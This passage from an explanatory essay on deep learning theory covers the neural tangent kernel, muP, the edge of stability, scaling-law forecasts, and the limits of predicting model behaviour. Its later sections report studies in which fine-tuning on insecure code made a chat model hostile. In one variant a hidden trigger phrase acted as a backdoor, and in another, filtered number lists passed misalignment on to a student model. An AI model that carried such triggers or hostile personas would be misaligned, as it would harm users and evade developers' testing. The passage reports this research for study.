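| 4 | 60.20 | 65.52 | 80.93 | 75.93 |
| 6 | 64.11 | 66.03 | 83.75 | 76.73 |
| 11 | 69.48 | 65.90 | 82.92 | 77.43 |
| 21 | 75.57 | 64.09 | 83.30 | 77.08 |

The kernels did better than the shallowest networks but worse than the deeper ones. Without pooling, extra layers raised the network's accuracy from 60% to 76% but did not improve the kernel's. Arora and colleagues concluded that theories based on the kernel probably could not fully explain the success of neural networks.

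The gap was far larger when Chizat and colleagues forced two standard image networks to train lazily. A wide VGG-11 network scored 61.7% on CIFAR-10 when linearised and 89.7% when trained normally. For a wide ResNet, the scores were 56.7% and 91.0%. But the linearised networks classified only 61.0% and 55.0% of the training images correctly, which means that much of the gap came from slow training rather than poor generalisation.

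*Enhanced Convolutional Neural Tangent Kernels* (2019) reached 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with an improved kernel, matching the 2012 AlexNet. That kernel corresponds to an infinitely wide network in which only the last layer learns. We therefore can't tell from a single accuracy score whether kernels and networks learn in the same way.

Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how quickly real networks and their infinite-width kernels improve with more data. They trained a convolutional network to tell dogs from horses in a large set of artificial images resembling CIFAR-10. The network's test error fell in proportion to n^−0.307, where n is the number of training images, while the kernel's fell as n^−0.213. Ten times as much data therefore divided the network's error by about 2.0 and the kernel's by about 1.6,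 so the network's advantage grew with the training set. This advantage remained when they changed the learning rate, the batch size and the stopping rule.

Vyas and colleagues also widened the network while keeping the training set at 4,000 images. Test error improved at first, then got worse and moved towards the kernel's error. The proofs behind the kernel require a network much wider than the number of training examples, but practical networks are usually much narrower. Vyas and colleagues do not claim that widening has this effect for every dataset and architecture, but a general theory would have to explain why it did here.

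The kernel is still useful where parameters change only a little. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a trained language model to a particular task, is close to linear. The model has already learned its features by then, so the kernel does not have to explain where they came from.

### A limit in which features move

Around 2018, several groups studied a different infinite-width limit, which divides the output by n instead of √n. In the same one-step calculation, each slope is now about 1/n, so the learning rate has to grow in proportion to n to compensate.

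| | Dividing by √n | Dividing by n |
|---|---|---|
| Output before training | about 1 | about 1/√n |
| Learning rate | constant | proportional to n |
| Change in each feature after one step | about 1/√n | about 1 |
| Change in the output after one step | about 1 | about 1 |

An infinitely wide network of this kind starts with an output of zero and learns by changing its features. Theorists call this the mean-field limit, after a method in physics that replaces the forces between many particles with their average effect. They track how the distribution of weights across all the neurons changes during training, rather than following each neuron. Chizat and Bach proved that training such a network with one hidden layer leads to the lowest possible loss if the starting weights are varied enough.

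Simon and colleagues repeated an experiment that shows the difference in a finite network. A "teacher" network with three hidden units labelled points on a plane, and a "student" network with 200 hidden units learned to copy it. With an output multiplier of 0.1, the student's weights grew and gathered around the teacher's three directions. With a multiplier of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss still fell.

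The two limits also help explain the experiments on width. In the networks that Vyas and colleagues widened, features stopped moving as the width grew, and performance suffered. Yang and Hu instead used a scaling that keeps features moving. On Word2Vec and on learning new handwritten characters from a few examples, their infinitely wide networks did better than finite ones, which improved towards the limit as they grew wider. Great width seems to hurt performance when it suppresses feature learning, though these few tasks don't establish a general rule.

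### Tensor Programs and the learning rate

For several years, the mean-field limit covered mainly networks with one hidden layer. Greg Yang, then at Microsoft Research, extended the idea to deep networks in a series of papers called Tensor Programs. The method represents a whole training run as a sequence of matrix multiplications and simple functions applied to each number separately. In a very wide layer, the activities of the units behave almost like independent draws from one distribution, so one can calculate the distribution for each layer and training step from the earlier distributions.

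Yang and Hu classified the ways of scaling a network with its width. In each layer, the weights have a multiplier, a starting size and a learning rate, each of which scales as some power of the width. Some choices of these powers make the numbers in the network grow without bound as the width increases, and others prevent training from changing the output. Yang and Hu proved that every remaining choice leads to either a fixed kernel or feature learning, but not both. The proof assumes certain smooth nonlinear functions and a number of training steps that does not grow with the width.

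The usual scaling, which was the default in the software library PyTorch, falls in the kernel regime. It is stable only if the learning rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the network's width, and the change in features during training then shrinks to zero as the width grows. Yang and Hu proposed the maximal update parameterisation, or µP, in which every layer changes as much as it can without the network's values growing without bound. *Training Neural Networks at Any Scale* (2025) describes µP as the only scaling, apart from equivalent versions, that gives the strongest stable feature learning. For a network with one hidden layer, µP is the same as the mean-field scaling.

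This led to the prediction that, under the usual scaling, the highest learning rate at which a network can still train should fall in inverse proportion to its width. The highest rate for a width of 128 would then be 64 times too high for a width of 8,192. Under µP, the highest rate should not depend on width. Yang and Hu trained networks of various widths on CIFAR-10 and found both patterns.

*Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned the prediction into a method for tuning large models. Engineers search for good settings on a small model that uses µP, then apply the same settings to the large one without tuning it. The paper extended µP to Adam, a popular alternative to plain SGD, and tested the method on machine translation, language models and image classification. In one experiment, transformers (the architecture behind current language models) of several widths were trained on WikiText-2, a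 collection of Wikipedia text. The best learning rate fell as the models became wider under the usual scaling, but stayed almost constant under µP.

µP does not supply the learning rate itself. It gives only the power of the width by which the rate should change, and engineers still have to find the starting value by trial. The theory also describes networks far wider than the training set is large, and says little about how soon the best settings stop changing. Simon and colleagues therefore conclude that it does not fully account for how well the transfer works. They cite later studies suggesting that a few statistics of the weight matrices settle quickly as width grows and largely determine the best settings.

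### Did anyone need the theory to find the rule?

Even sceptics count µP as a success. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)* calls it perhaps the clearest application of modern deep learning theory and reports that some people would call it the only one. But the same essay notes that one can rederive µP from a toy model. A reader replied that the rule is "just solving for the values of the parameters that keep activation magnitudes stable".

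Deriving µP requires both that activations stay stable and that features change by the same amount at any network width. The kernel scaling meets only the first requirement, and theorists recognised the importance of the second by comparing the two limits. Still, the one-step calculation above takes only a few lines and gives the right scaling for one hidden layer. An engineer who asked how to meet both requirements could have found it without Tensor Programs. The full theory also proves that the scaling works for deep networks throughout training, and that no third kind of behaviour exists within the family of scalings it covers.

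The history partly supports the theorists. Engineers had long used rough calculations of this kind to choose the size of the starting weights, yet in 2020 the common default still required a different learning rate at each width. The essay also traces Yang's method to earlier work at Google Brain on how signals travel through random networks, and cites this as evidence that the field makes cumulative progress. It adds that none of this work explains why overparameterised networks generalise.

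### The edge of stability

µP relates the best learning rate to the width of a network. Another line of work concerns what the learning rate does during training, and it began with an experiment that contradicted the usual theory of optimisation.

That theory starts with a loss of ½λθ², where the curvature λ is the sharpness. The slope is λθ, so each step of gradient descent multiplies θ by a fixed number:

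θ(new) = θ − ηλθ = (1 − ηλ)θ

θ shrinks only if this multiplier lies between −1 and 1, which requires λ to be less than 2/η. That is why a learning rate of 0.1 is stable only below a sharpness of 20. At 21, the multiplier is −1.1, and after 50 steps the swings are more than 100 times larger.

Textbook proofs therefore assume a learning rate small enough to keep the sharpness below 2/η throughout training, so that every step lowers the loss. In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the sharpness of three kinds of network while training them on CIFAR-10, with each gradient computed from the whole training set. As Simon and colleagues describe the result, the sharpness rose to 2/η and then stayed at or just above it, for every learning rate they show. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

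The result was surprising because training settled in a region where the textbook guarantee no longer applies, and the loss still fell in the long run, though not at every step. It was also surprising that the sharpness adapted to the learning rate in these experiments, because people had thought of sharpness as a property of the problem, to which they had to adapt the learning rate.

Alex Damian and colleagues explained in 2022 why the swings do not grow without limit. A loss with two parameters shows the main idea:

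L = ½cθ²

Here c is both the sharpness in the direction of θ and a parameter that training can change. The loss's slope with respect to c is ½θ², which is never negative, so every step reduces c, and larger swings in θ reduce it faster. If the learning rate is 0.1, c starts at 21 and θ starts at 1, then after ten steps the swings have grown to about 1.8 and c has fallen just below 20. The swings then start to shrink. In a real network, something pushes the sharpness up again once the swings are small, so it hovers around the threshold. Theorists can prove that this upward push occurs in deep linear networks, but they can't yet explain it quantitatively in realistic nonlinear ones.

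In 2025, Cohen and colleagues went beyond explaining the effect and predicted the path the parameters take during training. They split this path into a smooth average and the swings around it. The average path follows the gradient of the loss plus a penalty on curvature, whose strength depends partly on the learning rate. For several training algorithms, this description closely matched the measured paths of realistic networks. Simon and colleagues conclude that researchers now understand mathematically what the learning rate does when each gradient uses the whole training set.

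However, most engineers train with small random batches, and theorists have extended the description to them only in special cases. The description also requires the actual network's gradients and curvature throughout training, so predicting where training will end still requires computing the path numerically from the network and its data. How the penalty on curvature affects performance on new data remains unsettled, since flatter minima do not always generalise better.

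### Models that are nonlinear throughout

Linear networks and the neural tangent kernel each remove one source of nonlinearity. More recent models keep both and simplify something else, usually the data. In one common type, the inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution, and the correct answer depends on only a few combinations of them. For example, an input might be 1,000 numbers, with the answer determined by a single weighted sum of them. A network that learns features can adjust its weights to match those in the sum, and theorists have proved that it needs fewer examples than a kernel, whose features are fixed in advance.

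Work from 2025 gives exact results for networks with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. These results describe how the loss falls during training and how it depends on the size of the network and the dataset. Other models from the same year describe simplified versions of attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different parts of a text. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) adapts the older linear theory to networks of rectified linear units by describing them with linear modules. *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning* (2024) solves a very small finite-width network that shows both kernel behaviour and feature learning, but says that a comprehensive theory of the two in finite networks "remains elusive".

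Unlike the kernel, these models show in detail how a network can discover useful features. But a calculation for squared units on random inputs doesn't carry over to attention or to natural images. Simon and colleagues write that each model captures a part of nonlinear learning, "yet no unified framework has emerged". *A primer on analytical learning dynamics of nonlinear neural networks* also calls the general problem open, but shows that it is solvable in the restricted case where one network learns from another.

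Depth causes further difficulties. Many modern networks have residual connections, which add each layer's output to a running total. Theorists can keep this total finite as the number of layers grows by dividing each layer's contribution by the depth or by the square root of the depth. Dividing by the depth makes the total change smoothly from layer to layer, while dividing by the square root makes it wander randomly, and transformers scaled in these two ways end up with qualitatively different solutions. Theorists don't yet know which limit better describes real networks. The order in which they take the limits of network size and dataset size can also matter. If the network becomes infinitely large while the dataset stays the same size, it can fit the data perfectly, and the theory then cannot describe how performance depends on model size.

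*Neural networks* defines a "gold standard" for understanding deep learning as an exact solution for the training and generalisation errors at every moment, for any depth and any structure in the data. Theorists have met parts of this standard separately by solving deep linear networks, wide networks whose features stay fixed, and shallow nonlinear networks that learn from artificial data. Nobody has solved a model that combines many nonlinear layers, finite width, changing features, and training in small random batches on data like photographs or text.

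## What can be predicted about a model before it is trained?

No solvable model describes a modern language model, but developers must still choose its size and training data before paying to train it. They can use formulas to forecast the loss of a model hundreds of times more expensive than any they have trained, in good cases to within 1%. Forecasts of what the model will be able to do, such as solve mathematics problems, are much less reliable, though they improved in 2026. Developers mostly discover how it behaves, for example whether it gives harmful advice, after training it.

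Nguyen names two frameworks that can extrapolate a meaningful distance beyond existing experiments: scaling laws for loss, and infinite-width theories that show how the best learning rate changes with model size. Researchers also know some rougher regularities. Networks that train on new data tend to forget the old, and language models sometimes repeat passages from their training text. But theory rarely provides a precise prediction, so researchers usually start from a result they can reproduce and explore from there. Most of the field's successes therefore come from trial and error.

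### Forecasting the loss

A language model's loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss follows power laws, in which each doubling of one quantity multiplies another by the same factor. With enough data, doubling the number of parameters multiplied the loss by about 0.95 at every size they tested. Among networks of the same size, varying the ratio of width to depth 40-fold changed the loss by only a few per cent.

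Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula that combines model size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since the next word can't always be guessed. The other two terms are the extra loss from limited parameters and limited text. Researchers can't derive the five constants from the theory of networks, so they fit them to the losses of models they have already trained.

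Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again:

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The table shows this version applied to two DeepMind models, with rounded figures. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the two models took nearly the same amount of computation to train.

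| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss of a perfect predictor | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. Before training Chinchilla, Hoffmann and colleagues predicted from their own fits that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on more than four times as much text, would do slightly better. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of documents, although they caution that its larger training set might have contained some of the test passages.

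### Why two scaling laws gave conflicting advice

Developers had previously followed the advice of Kaplan and colleagues, who concluded that the best model size grows as computing power raised to the power 0.73. Under this rule, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor, about 3.2 in this case.

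Such an exponent follows from the formula. With a fixed amount of compute, a larger model has to train on less text, so one size gives the lowest loss. Minimising the formula under this constraint shows that the best size grows as compute raised to the power β/(α + β). With the refitted constants, the exponent is 0.3658/0.7136, or about 0.51.

Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, found out why the two groups disagreed. They began with a setup like that of Kaplan and colleagues, whose measured exponent had been 0.88 before they adjusted it to 0.73, and corrected one thing at a time. These are their results on a large collection of web text:

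| Setup | Exponent for the best model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.835 |
| Also counting the computation in the last layer | 0.706 |
| Also shortening the warm-up | 0.602 |
| Also matching the learning-rate schedule to each run | 0.571 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size, with a constant learning rate | 0.497 |

Leaving out the last layer had made small models appear to need much less compute than they did. Kaplan and colleagues had also raised the learning rate gradually over the first 1.6 billion tokens or so for every model, and small models needed extra text just to get through this warm-up. Both mistakes distorted the results for small models most, which made the best model size appear to grow too quickly with compute.

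Correcting the learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed, moved the exponent only from 0.602 to 0.571, and the last setup agreed with their law without lowering the learning rate at all. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) adds that Kaplan and colleagues had excluded embedding parameters, which convert tokens into lists of numbers, from their parameter count. Simulating models that followed Hoffmann's formula, but with Kaplan's small sizes and way of counting parameters, gave an exponent close to 0.73.

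Hoffmann and colleagues also made a mistake in one of their three methods, which implied that a model of Chinchilla's size should train on about 70 tokens per parameter. The other two methods gave about 20, the ratio used to train Chinchilla. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the problem to a fitting program that stopped too early, and their corrected fit also gives about 20. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) then found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the original parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but the ratio stayed near 20 whichever count they used.

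The practical rule therefore still stands, but the episode shows the problem with measuring exponents without being able to derive them. Measured values ranged from 0.5 to nearly 0.9 because of differences in accounting and tuning, and researchers had no theory they could use to identify which value was suspicious.

### How far can the fits extrapolate?

Some scaling laws have accurately predicted the results of training runs much larger than the ones they were fitted to. An open research project trained a series of language models called Delphi and registered a forecast of the largest model's final loss in advance. The forecast was based on runs that used 300 times less computing power than that model, and it came within 0.2% of the actual loss, according to Marin's *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, the published description of one of the Delphi models. The method also works outside language.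 In *Predict before you train* (2026), physicists fitted a scaling law to small models of particle-collision data and then trained five larger ones, with up to 113 times as much computing power as any model in the fit. The law's predictions for the larger models were off by at most 0.66%.

However, a different formula or fitting method can do much worse on the same data. *Meta Models* (2026) fitted the Chinchilla formula to 81 of the smaller Delphi runs and used it to predict the loss of seven larger ones. The predictions were off by an average of 0.149 nats, nearly six times the predicted difference between Gopher and Chinchilla. The Delphi team's forecast was off by 0.018 nats. The most accurate method, with an average error of 0.009 nats, used a neural network to correct the formula's mistakes. This method predicts the loss very accurately but doesn't explain why the loss has that value.

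Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, examined how firmly the data determine the constants. For each of four published sets of training runs, they looked for other constants that matched the measurements at least as well as those from the standard fitting procedure. They then extrapolated these fits to 300 times the largest measured budget, where estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of between 14 and 146. Part of this difference arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in an artificial example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of about 75.

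Forecasts of the loss can be accurate despite such disagreement, because the loss curve is nearly flat at large scales. In the worked example, giving Chinchilla ten times as many parameters and ten times as much text would take 100 times as much compute but lower the predicted loss only from 1.97 to 1.89. A small error in the loss can therefore correspond to a very large error in the compute budget.

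Researchers are still revising the formula. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a version that cut the prediction error on the most distant models about sixfold when fitted to a limited selection of runs, but only slightly when fitted to the full set. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, warns that differences in the formula, training setup and fitting method can lead to significantly different conclusions.

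### Can anyone derive an exponent?

Simon and colleagues count the prediction of scaling laws among the main open problems for a theory of deep learning. The most direct attempt on language so far is by Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. They wanted to predict how quickly the loss falls as the training set grows, when neither model size nor computing power is the limit. Their argument uses two properties of the text:

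1. Tokens close together are strongly related, and the relation weakens with distance. Cagnetta and colleagues measured its strength at a distance of n tokens and found that it falls roughly as n^−β.
2. In a training set of P tokens, random fluctuations have a size of about P^−1/2. The model can detect a relation only if it is stronger than this noise, so it can use context up to a distance n\* at which n\*^−β equals P^−1/2. That gives n\* = P^(1/(2β)).
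3. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next token easier to predict. The remaining uncertainty approaches its minimum as n^−γ.
4. If the model quickly learns to use all the context within reach, the loss above the minimum is proportional to n\*^−γ, which equals P^(−γ/(2β)).

This β is unrelated to the β in Hoffmann's formula. For TinyStories, a collection of simple AI-written stories, the researchers measured γ as 0.325 and β as 0.88. The predicted exponent is 0.325/1.76, or about 0.185, so doubling the data should remove about 12% of the avoidable loss. For a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141, or about 9% per doubling. Transformers trained from scratch on each collection improved at rates consistent with these predictions, although the uncertainty for Wikipedia was large.

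The theory also passed a more detailed test. It implies that loss curves measured separately for each context length should coincide when their axes are rescaled using γ and β, and they nearly did.

This derivation gives an exponent that researchers previously had to fit, but not the loss, the effect of model size or the best way to divide a budget. Counting every possible context is impractical, so Cagnetta and colleagues had to estimate γ with trained language models. Their assumption that models quickly learn to use the available context probably fails for shallow networks and kernel methods. The experiments also reached only a few tens of tokens of useful context, whereas current models train on trillions of tokens and can take in more than 100,000 at once. Language statistics also cannot fully explain scaling laws, since Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments in which power laws appeared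 even though the data had no obvious power-law structure.

### Why abilities are harder to forecast

Small differences in loss can accompany large differences in ability. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 0.03 nats, but on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Gopher scored 60.0% and Chinchilla 67.6%. Experienced forecasters had expected the best score in June 2023 to be 63.4%, which Chinchilla exceeded in March 2022. A forecast of the loss also does not show whether a model will be worth its cost. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical improvements were in line with scaling laws.

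The way benchmarks award points can make a model's performance harder to predict. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer et al., 2023) argues that some sudden jumps in performance come from all-or-nothing scoring. If a ten-token answer earns a point only when every token is correct, a model that gets each token right half the time, independently of the others, scores about 0.1%. At 70% per token it scores about 3%, and at 90% about 35%. Steady improvement per token therefore produces a score that barely changes at first and then rises sharply.

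*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer et al., 2024) describes a different problem with multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 3%, with the rest spread over text that isn't among the choices. A larger model raises these to 5% and 6%. Its loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.9 to 3.0 nats, but it still picks the wrong answer. Forecasting accuracy therefore also requires forecasting the probability of each wrong answer. In the paper's tests of five model families on twelve benchmarks, each step from the raw probability to the final score weakened the relationship with scale.

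*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement with scale on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other tasks, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, varied too much or showed no trend.

Even a clear trend may depend on how the experiment is set up. Lourie and colleagues used CoQA, a question-answering test, to compare models trained on two collections of web text. For a given loss, one collection seemed to produce better models when they measured the loss on web text, and the other when they measured it on computer code. On a common-sense test, one research group's models followed a clean trend, while another group's improved and then declined. Lourie and colleagues accept that better methods may overcome these difficulties.

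A smooth trend in average loss can hide groups for which a model performs much worse. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) trained 255 transformers to track how the performance gaps between different kinds of text change with scale.

### Better forecasts in 2026

Some newer results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* reports that, when the number of training tokens per parameter is fixed, a law with only two constants accurately describes how benchmark accuracy rises with computing power in models of up to 17 billion parameters. This may not contradict Lourie and colleagues, since keeping the recipe fixed removes some of the differences that disrupt a trend. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead assumes that no simple formula suits every task, and trains a neural network to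 forecast accuracy from the losses on individual tokens.

Neither approach gets much information from models that score zero, as small models often do on hard tests. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) got around this by giving the models help. In one version, the models saw a worked solution with some of the words hidden. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Delphi models below a certain size solved almost nothing unaided. When they could see half the words, all but the smallest scored above 7%.

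Accuracy rose smoothly with both the amount of help and the size of the model. Apart from upper and lower limits on the score, it depended on a single sum:

β₁C + β₂H + β₃

C is the logarithm of the computing power used in training, and H is the amount of help. A given amount of help therefore has the same effect as multiplying computing power by a fixed factor, throughout the range. The researchers fitted this rule to small models with various amounts of help, then set H to zero and C to the value for a large model.

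Their most accurate forecast for Delphi used another kind of help, in which a stronger model that could see the solution influenced the choice of each token. The forecast relied on models with at most a thousandth of the largest model's computing power, and it came within three percentage points of the largest model's GSM8K score of 25.9%. A standard scaling law missed by 13 points. Across several families of models and three benchmarks, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

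This is a large improvement, but van Adrichem and colleagues made these forecasts for models that already existed. Forecasting a model that nobody has trained remains a harder test. The hints also require a benchmark with known solutions, so they can show when a model will probably pass an existing test, but they can't reveal an ability that nobody thought to measure.

### Training on bad code

Even an accurate forecast of the loss may not help predict a model's behaviour, meaning what it tends to do with its abilities. Hoffmann and colleagues had Gopher and Chinchilla each write 25,000 passages and scored them with an automatic detector of toxic language. Chinchilla predicted text better, but the average toxicity scores were almost identical, at 0.081 for Gopher and 0.087 for Chinchilla.

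Nguyen points out that theory often gives no way to specify in advance when a network will remain reliable, and that there is no generally valid test of whether an input is too different from the training data. People can easily construct inputs that fool a network, but they have trouble predicting or preventing such failures.

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on 6,000 examples in which the assistant answered a programming request with code that had a security flaw and didn't mention the flaw. None of the examples contained advice about life or opinions about people or AI.

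The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what to do when bored or what it would wish for. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, including recommendations of dangerous acts and claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had chosen in advance, the modified model gave such answers about 6% of the time.

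Models fine-tuned on secure code did not change in this way. Models fine-tuned on the same insecure code did not noticeably do so either when the researchers rewrote the requests so that the user wanted the code for a computer security class. The change therefore depended on the assistant giving insecure code to someone who hadn't asked for it. In another experiment, the insecure code appeared in the training data only after requests that contained a trigger phrase. The resulting model gave hostile answers when the phrase was present and otherwise seemed normal.

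There is some evidence that specialists did not expect this result. Before publication, the team gave other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues, reports that the survey showed the result was highly unexpected. Ratings of surprise are weaker evidence than forecasts with probabilities, but no theory of the time had predicted the effect, let alone a rate of 20% or the exception for the security class.

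A popular explanation is that the model had learned from ordinary text to imitate many kinds of people, and that fine-tuning on treacherous code made it more likely to imitate a malicious one. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in 2025, when they identified patterns of internal activity associated with a "toxic persona" and could strengthen or weaken the hostile behaviour by changing them. They also found that further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely restored normal behaviour.

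Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with other narrow datasets, including bad medical advice, and in models with as few as half a billion parameters. Developers can now expect training on harmful examples in one area to affect a model's behaviour in others. But they learned this from experiments, and they still can't calculate how strong the effect will be for a given dataset and model.

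### Numbers that transmit a preference

Theorists have done slightly better with another unexpected result, reported in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing anything that wasn't a number, they fine-tuned a copy of the original model, the "student", on these lists. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before the fine-tuning.

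Harmful behaviour also passed from teacher to student. When the teacher was a model fine-tuned on insecure code, students trained only on numbers it generated gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, even though the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The effect generally disappeared when teacher and student came from different original models.

Cloud and colleagues proved a small theorem that accounts for part of this. Suppose that teacher and student both start with parameters θ₀, and that the teacher then moves a short distance Δ. As in the derivation of the neural tangent kernel, its output on any input x changes by approximately:

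∇f(x) · Δ

The student now takes one small gradient step to make its own output on x more like the teacher's. If the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs, and η is the learning rate, the student moves by:

η (∇f(x) · Δ) ∇f(x)

To find out whether teacher and student have moved in similar directions, one multiplies the two movements together as a dot product:

η (∇f(x) · Δ)²

A square can't be negative, so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever x is. If the square isn't zero, the student moves at least partly in the same direction. Suppose the teacher took a gradient step that increased its preference for owls. A small enough step by the student will then increase the student's preference for owls too, even if x is a list of numbers. The argument doesn't apply when the two start from different parameters, because the same change in output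 can then require quite different changes in the parameters.

Cloud and colleagues also showed the effect in a small image classifier. They trained the student only to copy some extra outputs of the teacher, which had no assigned meaning, on images of random noise. Although its training included no handwritten digits or labels, the student could then recognise more than half of the MNIST test digits, provided that it had started from the same parameters as the teacher.

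The theorem falls well short of predicting the experimental results, because it covers one very small step, whereas the students took many steps on a filtered sample of the teacher's text. The teacher in the owl experiment had only been given an instruction to favor owls, so its parameters had not changed. The proof also gives only the direction of the change, not its size, so it could not have predicted the 60% figure. But it identifies a condition that matters in the experiments, which is that the teacher and student share a starting point. Nobody has yet derived a comparable condition for emergent misalignment.

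### What this means for AI safety

Loss is probably easier to predict than benchmark scores or behaviour in new situations because it is an average over a very large number of tokens. Many individual errors cancel out, as do some of the effects of training's chaotic sensitivity. A benchmark score depends on whether the model crosses a threshold on each question. Behaviour in a new situation depends on which of the many functions that fit the training data the network has learned, and there is no general theory of which one it will learn.

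AI safety depends most on this last kind of prediction. Developers want to know before training, or at least before release, whether a model will deceive its users or help with an attack. They can't learn that from a forecast that its loss will be 1.97. Forecasts of ability are more useful, and van Adrichem and colleagues suggest that safety teams could use them to predict the scale at which models acquire dangerous skills. Developers would then have time to prepare safeguards, but they still wouldn't know whether the model will use those skills harmfully.

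Developers therefore rely mainly on testing the finished model to find out how it behaves. Testing can miss problems. In the trigger phrase experiment, a tester who didn't know the phrase could ask thousands of questions and find nothing wrong. Filtering the training data for harmful content can also miss them, because the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments looked harmless.

Safety is one of the main reasons Simon and colleagues want a theory. They argue that a technology is hard to regulate when nobody can clearly describe it, and that a theory could identify which variables matter. But the theory they expect would mainly describe averages and other coarse statistics. For developers to have foreseen how the model trained on insecure code would behave, the theory would also have had to predict how a few thousand examples change a model's answers to questions on topics that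 don't appear in those examples.

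## Does a theory of learning need a theory of data first?

What a network learns depends on its training data, and nobody has a compact mathematical description of photographs or text. Some researchers therefore think a theory of deep learning needs a theory of data, and a pessimist might add that we will never have either. A theorem from the 1990s supports part of this argument by showing that a learning algorithm can succeed only if its built-in assumptions match the data. But a theory of learning may need only a few properties of the data, and theorists have already used some of these to make predictions.

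### The no-free-lunch theorem

Wolpert (1996) showed in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that all learning algorithms have the same average performance on unseen examples across every possible rule. Researchers call this the no-free-lunch theorem.

Suppose a learner has seen the labels of all but three possible inputs, and each label is 0 or 1. Whatever it has learned, it has to make three predictions, say 1, 1, 0. The true labels could be any of eight combinations:

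| Wrong predictions | True labels | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110 | 1 |
| 1 | 010, 100, 111 | 3 |
| 2 | 000, 011, 101 | 3 |
| 3 | 001 | 1 |

Over the eight cases, the learner makes 24 predictions and gets 12 wrong, or 50%. A learner that made different predictions would have the same combinations of right and wrong answers, but in different rows. Even a sensible procedure like cross-validation, which picks the algorithm that does best on held-out examples, does no better on average than picking the one that does worst on them.

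Averaging in this way treats each unseen label as a fair coin toss, whatever the learner has seen. In *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) agree with earlier critics that this amounts to assuming learning is impossible. Wolpert had argued that anyone who claims an algorithm is better than chance must justify a different assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert's assumption needs justifying too.

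They defend a weaker result that doesn't involve an average. For any algorithm that uses only the data, there is some situation where it does badly and another algorithm does well. For example, if the true labels are 001, the learner above gets everything wrong and a learner with the opposite preferences gets everything right.

A network's success must therefore come from a match between its inductive bias and some structure in the data. This rules out explanations that mention only the network. For example, large networks can approximate almost any function, but that can't explain why they generalise, because it leaves open which functions they tend to learn and which ones occur in real data.

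Theorists don't necessarily have to describe the world first. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions. Theorists can then prove that the algorithm does about as well as those assumptions allow. They could make a theory of deep learning conditional in the same way, by showing what a network will learn if its data have certain properties. To apply it to photographs, someone would still have to find out which of those properties photographs have.

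### Do the failures of theory point to data?

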